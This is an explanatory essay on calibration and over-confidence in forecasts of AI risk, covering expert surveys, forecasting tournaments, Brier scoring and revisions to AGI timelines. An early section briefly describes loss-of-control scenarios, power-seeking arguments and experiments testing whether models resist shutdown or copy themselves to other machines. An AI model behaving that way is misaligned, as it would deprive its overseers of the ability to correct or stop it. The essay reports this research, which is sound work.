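# Epistemic humility and over-confidence in the debate over AI risk

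## What is disputed about AI risk, and why can it not be settled soon?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will seriously harm people. The harms that writers discuss range from biased hiring software to human extinction, and disagreement is widest about the most severe ones. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover. The plainest existential risk is extinction, but another is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Researchers with similar training who work on similar systems put the chance of an existential outcome anywhere from zero to near certainty.

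### Four questions under one name

The question of whether AI is dangerous includes several narrower ones. The first is how soon AI will match people at most kinds of work. A person's answer is called their AI timelines. The second is whether such systems, if they arrive, will stay under human control. The third is how probable it is that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A person's estimate of this probability is informally called their p(doom). The fourth is what governments, companies and researchers should do in response.

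The answers are only loosely related. Two people who disagree about almost everything else in the debate may both put the chance of extinction at 10%, one because she doubts that very capable AI will come this century, the other because he expects it within five years and trusts engineers to contain it.

Loss of control is the disputed risk with the least direct evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as a situation in which advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes arguments from Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith for expecting this outcome. Cotra argues that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI will probably lead to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures.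 Carlsmith worries that a system pursuing certain goals would have reason to gather power, since power helps with most goals. Experimenters can test for parts of this scenario, such as whether a model resists shutdown or copies itself to another machine, but those tests do not show that any current system could bring about the whole scenario. The Singapore Consensus describes assessing this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

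### What people answer

The best-known figures come from a survey conducted in autumn 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but the equivalent date for every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a gap of about seventy years is hard to defend, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it.

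More recent forecasts vary just as widely. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what skilled people do, by 2050. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones.

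In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median, as in this invented set of ten: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median here is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, with the last two answers making up almost three quarters of the total. In the real survey, half of the respondents said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The experts neither clustered around 16% nor agreed on 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. This spread is the main finding, and a newspaper that prints only the median or the mean leaves it out.

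The wording of the question also affects the answers. Another group of respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human *inability to control* future AI. This cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from all AI causes, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with firm, worked-out views would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

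Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings gave similar medians. But all four mention extinction, so comparing them would not reveal a slant they share. Only 15% of the people invited took part, which is normal for a large expert survey but leaves room for people interested in the topic to be overrepresented.

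Newer polls give higher figures, mostly because they reached different people. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 attendees of a summit for people who work on existential risk. Their estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. People who think the danger is negligible seldom choose such work. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at Harvard University gave an average of 50.5% before anyone had spoken. Surveys of AI researchers at large may be skewed the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, which agreed closely on about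 10%. Their agreement adds little evidence because they are probably reproducing polls like these.

People divide differently on the fourth question, what to do, than on the other three. When the 2023 respondents were asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Yet 70% thought society should prioritize safety research more.

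### What the disagreement consists of

People on each side sometimes suspect that the other side cares about different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tested a similar idea on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many prominent AI researchers. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and to sort the premises into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and looked for root divergences, which are incompatible premises that would remain even if everything else were settled.

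Causal claims made up 40.1% of these roots, forecasts 25.7%, facts about the present 19.0%, and values 11.1%. Facts about the present made up a larger share of the premises, nearly 39%. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported in its abstract that there was no significant disagreement on moral values. Values account for more of the disagreement than that, but still only a small part.

The causal dispute is about how far AI's behaviour is designed and how far it emerges. Optimists tend to treat AI as an artefact that engineers design and improve step by step, with no reason to give it the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists see it as closer to a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they take opposite sides in this dispute. LeCun expects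 capability to arrive gradually and defences to improve alongside it, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and stresses that an existential risk allows no second attempt.

One podcast host's guests are only part of the debate, and they may say little about values because they take them for granted. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for this second problem by having the language models reconstruct unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the evaluative premises, but a language model's reconstruction is weaker evidence than a transcript.

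Economists have a similar argument, but with statistics to draw on. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and the moderate scenario falls in between. Respondents then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

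This design makes it possible to separate disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its effects. The tool is the law of total variance. For an outcome Y and a scenario S,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term on the right is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' averages. Karger and colleagues then split each term further, into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the differences between forecasters. The results for the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 were as follows.

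| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| A forecaster's own uncertainty inside a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between forecasters inside a scenario (effects of AI) | 16.1% |
| A forecaster's own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% |
| Differences between forecasters about the scenario (pace of AI) | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the actual disagreement is therefore about what capable AI would do to an economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. The 0.3% may be too low, because two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may picture rather different machines. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts a dispute over which of those two is coming as a dispute about effects. That distortion is probably small, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios, 2.0% and 2.6%, are close. A larger problem is applying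 the result to extinction, where the speed of progress may matter more. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagree partly about whether capability will come slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The top row of the table also shows that these economists were far less sure of their own forecasts than a list of their best guesses would suggest.

### Credence, calibration and over-confidence

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. A person is well calibrated if their credences match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the claims to which they give 70% come true. Over-confidence is being surer than one's evidence or record warrants. Epistemic humility is giving proper weight to the possibility that one is wrong. These definitions do not determine how high or low a credence should be.

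Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence, makes this easier to see. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a sceptic gives 10% to the claim that AI will escape human control within thirty years, and a laboratory then reports a result that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The sceptic's odds go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is 25%. A worried colleague who began at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, moves to 6 to 3, about 67%. Both have updated correctly and agree on the likelihood ratio, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 30 percentage points to about 42.

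The rule can also be used backwards, to check how much evidence a credence requires. Someone who started from even odds and now says 95% needs evidence with a combined ratio of 19 in favour of the claim, while someone who started there and now says 2% needs a ratio of 49 against it. If neither can produce evidence that strong, both are over-confident, and the one at 2% is more so, although 2% sounds cautious to most people. The result changes with the starting point. Someone who starts at 1%, perhaps because past predictions of the end of the world have all failed, needs a ratio of only about 2 in favour to reach 2%, but nearly 1,900 to reach 95%. Much of the argument over AI risk is about which starting probability to use.

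A 50% estimate of extinction from AI can also be over-confident. Someone who starts at 1% should move to 50% only on evidence that is 99 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Humanity can die out only once, so a person who gave 50% each to extinction by AI, by an engineered pandemic and by nuclear war would have probabilities adding up to an impossible 150%. If one in twenty alarming predictions comes true, someone who gives each of them 50% is badly calibrated, however undecided they feel. A moderate figure such as 10% is also over-confident if the person who holds it treats it as exact and won't change it in response to any argument.

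### Why waiting does not settle it

Weather forecasters can find out whether they are calibrated because they learn the outcome every day, and anyone can score their forecasts against it. Calibration can only be judged over a run of forecasts, such as many made at 10%. Extinction happens at most once, so the outcome cannot show whether a single 10% forecast of it was well calibrated.

Survival would not provide much evidence either. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 10% and another gives it 40%. If humanity survives, the outcome favours the first person by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, because the first gave survival 90% and the second gave it 60%. That evidence would also take some seventy years to arrive. Extinction would favour the second person by a ratio of 4, but nobody would be left to learn from it. For the same reason, as Grey and Segerie point out, the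 usual way of making a technology safer, by learning from its failures, is not available.

People may not even agree on what happened, because they define the terms differently. In the February survey of safety leaders, AGI meant AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and several respondents said that including manual jobs made their forecast dates later. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work and sets a limit on cost. "Disempowerment" is defined even more loosely. One safety leader would not count a future as disempowered if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. Another asked how much control most people have over their own time now. Those two could disagree about whether the same world in 2100 counted as disempowered.

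Forecasts of this kind can also change the outcomes they predict. If warnings lead governments to slow AI down and no disaster follows, those who gave them will say that the precautions worked, and sceptics will say that there was never any danger. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast for 2027 conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is reasonable, but if such a slowdown does happen, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast would have been right without it.

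Without one, their forecast could resolve within about a year, far sooner than most questions in this debate. But an answer about timing would not settle the question of control. Yampolskiy claims that nobody can guarantee safety permanently, and ten years of good behaviour by a powerful system would be consistent with both that claim and LeCun's confidence.

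## How good have forecasts of AI been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction, but forecasters have also made many predictions about AI that can be checked within a few years. Most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, though a smaller number, including some of the people best known for warning about AI, expected it to improve faster than it did.

### The tournament of 2022

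The largest scored record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on particular threats, such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this. The discussions did little to reduce the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about long-range risk, but the forecasts are a dated record of what each participant expected.

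By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these were about how well AI would do on demanding tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result AI systems went on to achieve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
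|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is a contest for gifted secondary-school pupils, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, where the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, where the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields,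 so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

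Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But the medians did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule. Taking the median also can't correct an error that nearly all participants share, such as their forecasts on AI being too low.

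### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 2.3% does not rule anything out, so it is not simply wrong when the event happens. Forecasting tournaments commonly grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a question with a yes-or-no answer,

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

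If we treat each group in the tournament as one forecaster, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast that an AI system would reach gold at the olympiad gets a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% forecast gets about 0.84. Both scores are very poor. If no AI system had reached gold, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, both nearly perfect.

The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is 10%. If she reports 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she rounds down to zero to look decisive, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, which is worse. In general, someone with credence q who reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

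One very bad score is weak evidence of over-confidence. Of 43 unrelated events that each have a 2.3% chance, about one should happen, so a forecaster who never had such a surprise would be giving unlikely events too much probability. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the four AI results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 according to the experts'.

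But the four outcomes were not independent, since faster progress in language models makes all of them more likely. The chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it is at most 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right figure for each group lies somewhere between that maximum and the figure that assumes independence. A single mistake about the pace of AI could have produced all four misses, and it would count for less than four separate mistakes.

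It is therefore more telling if forecasters repeat a mistake after seeing the results. Grey and Segerie describe two contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. In 2021 he asked professional forecasters to predict progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and they guessed too low. In a follow-up contest they again guessed too low for 2023. AI specialists underestimated progress even more than these forecasters did, whereas in the tournament the specialists underestimated it less, so it is hard to say which kind of expertise helps.

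### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, which are new each month. Panellists give reasons for their forecasts. For quantities, they give a median and usually also a 25th and a 75th percentile, which shows how unsure they are. In the first three waves, about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them.

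Some of the panel's forecasts have already failed. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, of which earlier models had together solved three and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The advance was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

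AI also progressed faster than experts expected on a question from the spring of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

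These early results somewhat overstate the problem. A forecast for 2030 can be proved too slow as early as 2026, but it can't be proved too fast until 2030. The first errors to appear will therefore be mostly underestimates, even if the panel's errors eventually turn out to be evenly balanced.

Forecasters have also disagreed about how soon AI would predict world events as well as top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver predicted that it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared both predictions with test results in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*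 objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters and has an interest in the answer, but it is right that an old baseline cannot prove parity. Even so, Cowen's guess looks much closer than Silver's.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous mathematical problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP's organisers asked experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. The median expert answered 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

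Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge worked with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

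This does not yet settle the forecast for 2027. Under the rules that Murphy and colleagues print, the answer is yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI, or people who had substantial help from AI, found a solution. The help counts as substantial only if at least three of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably could not have been made without it.

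Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helps to run the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute accepts a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. He concluded that the question could resolve yes by 2027 only if a solution was published before the end of 2025, and he put the probability of that resolution at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

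The panel's rules require a credible report, though, and the Clay Institute could announce that the problem has been solved before it pays out. If it announces this by the end of 2027, the median expert's forecast of 10% will score 0.81 and Mayland's 2% will score 0.96. If it says nothing until its waiting period is over, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.0004. Either way, we can infer little from a low figure for 2027 about what a panellist believed AI could do, because many panellists were thinking about the waiting period.

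Even with a deadline of 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance of a proof at 30% or less, and the most doubtful tenth put it at 10% or less. The proof came about fourteen months after they answered. Some of them had argued that the task would need "entirely new architectures", and one specialist wrote that current AI could not do this sort of creative mathematics at all. These confident claims about the limits of AI were soon proved wrong.

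Panellists with high forecasts deserve less credit than it seems, because many of them were right about the general direction but not for the specific reason they gave. They relied on a remark in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The Riemann proof settled a different problem and came from a different company.

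Small differences in a question's wording can determine whether an event counts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that the AI be "operating independently" and that the solution appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann proof, so the proof may not count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a near miss in LEAP in June 2026. The median expert had given even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the order did not count because the company had already released them.

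### How far the panel has moved

In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP's organisers asked panellists to rate how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The ten-point scale placed credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and by only 0.07 among the public. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first rating, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

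Someone could change their mind a good deal and still be among the 74%, because one point on the scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture, and the organisers offered only levels 5 to 10. After the same nine months of news, some people sharply raised their ratings and others sharply lowered theirs. The organisers regard the question as too subjective to resolve, so no later event will show who was right.

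For the question about the pace of progress, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's figure for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues wrongly present as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. Readers pointed out the error in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its report.

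### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some people have overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a more careful example. Its scenario begins in 2025 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, around the end of 2027.

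Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, but that their medians were later. For example, suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes one half.

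The scenario's authors have since checked its many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that by early 2026 measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. One clear miss was the prediction of an 85% score by mid-2025 on a standard test of fixing software bugs, where they found that progress had been surprisingly slow.

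They were grading their own work, with measures they had chosen. To their credit, they published an unflattering result. But the 65% is imprecise. When they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, a method they trusted less, the same data gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July, with more data, they raised their main estimate to about 75%.

Their timelines changed more than their grades did. The milestone they track most closely is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. When *AI 2027* appeared, Lifland's median for a slightly harder version of this milestone was 2030. By the end of 2025, when their group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model, his median was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

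Three months later both men shortened their timelines again, to mid-2030 and mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons. New models had kept METR's measure growing quickly, and both men now thought it was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. After seeing one impressive new model, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an AI would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. The change in doubling time is a response to measurements that anyone can check, while the change in task length is a judgement.

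*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026), published in August, shortened earlier timelines slightly and added two new ways of estimating them. Lifland and colleagues made a larger change in November, when they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029. The new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate, which is a wide range on which to base a forecast for a single year.

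A good forecaster can revise often, but the direction of each revision should be hard to predict, because a forecaster who knows which way the next one will go should make it now. Lifland's record is consistent with this, since his median moved later and then earlier. The size of the changes is more worrying. A median that can move by a year and a half in three months should come with a wide range, and readers who remember only the median date will be over-confident even if the forecaster was not.

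*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares different groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that the heads of AI companies somewhat overestimated it. Developments the company heads expected within six months took between six and eighteen. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. His ranking is consistent with the tournament and the panel, but it covers a period in which AI progress sped up, which favours whoever forecast the fastest progress. The same people's forecasts could prove far too fast in a slower period.

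### Does a good record make someone right about extinction?

The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views of long-range risk deserve more trust. They compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently hold any particular view of the risks.

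In the tournament, the more accurate participants gave neither higher nor lower estimates of risk than the less accurate ones, so accuracy there does not support either side. Sceptics sometimes cite the superforecasters' low estimates as the verdict of people with a proven record. Worried people can reply, correctly, that the superforecasters were badly wrong about AI benchmarks.

The result does not prove that skill at forecasting is useless for long-range questions. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 2/√169, or 0.15, before it stands out from chance. Luck in the scores makes a real connection harder to see, roughly according to the formula

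observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill).

The tournament had only 38 questions, many of them about things that barely changed, so luck probably played a large part. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest the tournament could detect.

Skill in forecasting tournaments may also not carry over to questions about extinction. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that clear-cut tournament questions do not represent the messiness of real situations. A forecaster can estimate the price of hydrogen from past prices and learn the answer in two years. Human extinction has no such history, so someone who is excellent at forecasting prices might be no better than anyone else at estimating its probability.

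The results themselves can still affect someone's view of the risk, whoever predicted them. In the panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the two scenarios equally likely should put the chance at 6%. If the surprises of 2025 and 2026 then raise their probability of rapid progress to 90%, their estimate should rise to 9.2%. Someone who thinks the danger has little to do with speed has no reason to change their estimate.

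Experts also expect greater benefits if AI progress is rapid. In the tenth wave, which ended in July 2026, the median expert forecast an American life expectancy of 95 years in 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. The organisers can then compare forecasters' accuracy over eight years with their views on risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

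## How do researchers and students form their first views?

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament argued for dozens of hours and still disagreed about extinction almost as much as when they began, so a person's first view matters a good deal. In the few candid published accounts, everyone picked up a first view from a book, a friend, a teacher or a job without first weighing the arguments on both sides, and looked at the arguments more closely later.

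### Books, clubs and friends

Many people come to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey in which a funder asked people to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Of the respondents, 25% named university groups, 20% named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. In total, 60% named something the funder was paying for. The funder has an interest in a high figure, although it did not give respondents a list of options. Because the question was about careers, the answers do not show how many people were already worried about AI when they joined a group.

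The researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* were all familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and tries to improve its members' reasoning. Three of them said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had helped bring them into the field.

People can accept or dismiss the same argument depending on who makes it. Wise (2022), in *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, recalls reading about AI risk on LessWrong in 2011. She accepted that badly designed AI "might be the end of everything", but she was committed to global health, could not see what a donor could usefully do, and thought of the people involved as "California tech guys". She began to take the risk seriously in 2017, when a friend, a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, became worried about it. A reader objected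 that her friend's alarm, not the arguments, had persuaded her, and Wise agreed. The friend's alarm was some evidence, because she had once worked at an AI safety institute and had been talking to old friends, but Wise responded mainly to the fact that her friend "felt like My People".

Where people study may matter too. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of extinction risk was 10% among those who graduated in Asia and 5% among those who graduated in North America or Europe. Researchers on all three continents can read the same papers, so the evidence about AI is unlikely to explain the difference.

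### Two newcomers

*Are we cooked?* is the diary of a Carnegie Mellon student who went to a three-day workshop in late March 2026, run by the AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard. On the flight there, the student wrote down some opinions to compare with later ones. The student thought that companies were exaggerating the arms race between America and China to escape regulation, that students should not drop out because the world would not end in five years, and that regulating AI or shutting it down might be easier than making it safe.

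On the first evening, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to write down the probability that AI would kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. Much of the weekend's conversation was about superintelligence arriving within two to six years, and on the second day the student talked from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next morning. On the flight home, the student wrote that there were "real reasons to think that AI might automate all research very soon", and had stopped assuming that a job at OpenAI was wrong in itself. Other opinions had barely changed. The student still wanted strict regulation, planned to go to graduate school and was unsure about superintelligence. The before-and-after comparison is slightly unclear because the student admits to having only half believed the first list.

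The student also recognised that they were stubborn and opinionated, and that they lived in a bubble at Carnegie Mellon, where people seldom talk about such dangers. But the workshop was a bubble too, since most people there already cared about AI safety. When someone there pointed out that the student had said superintelligence could not replace "true knowledge", the student wondered whether this belief was just a way of coping. It may have been, but a comforting belief can still be true, and three days of frightening conversation can also distort judgement.

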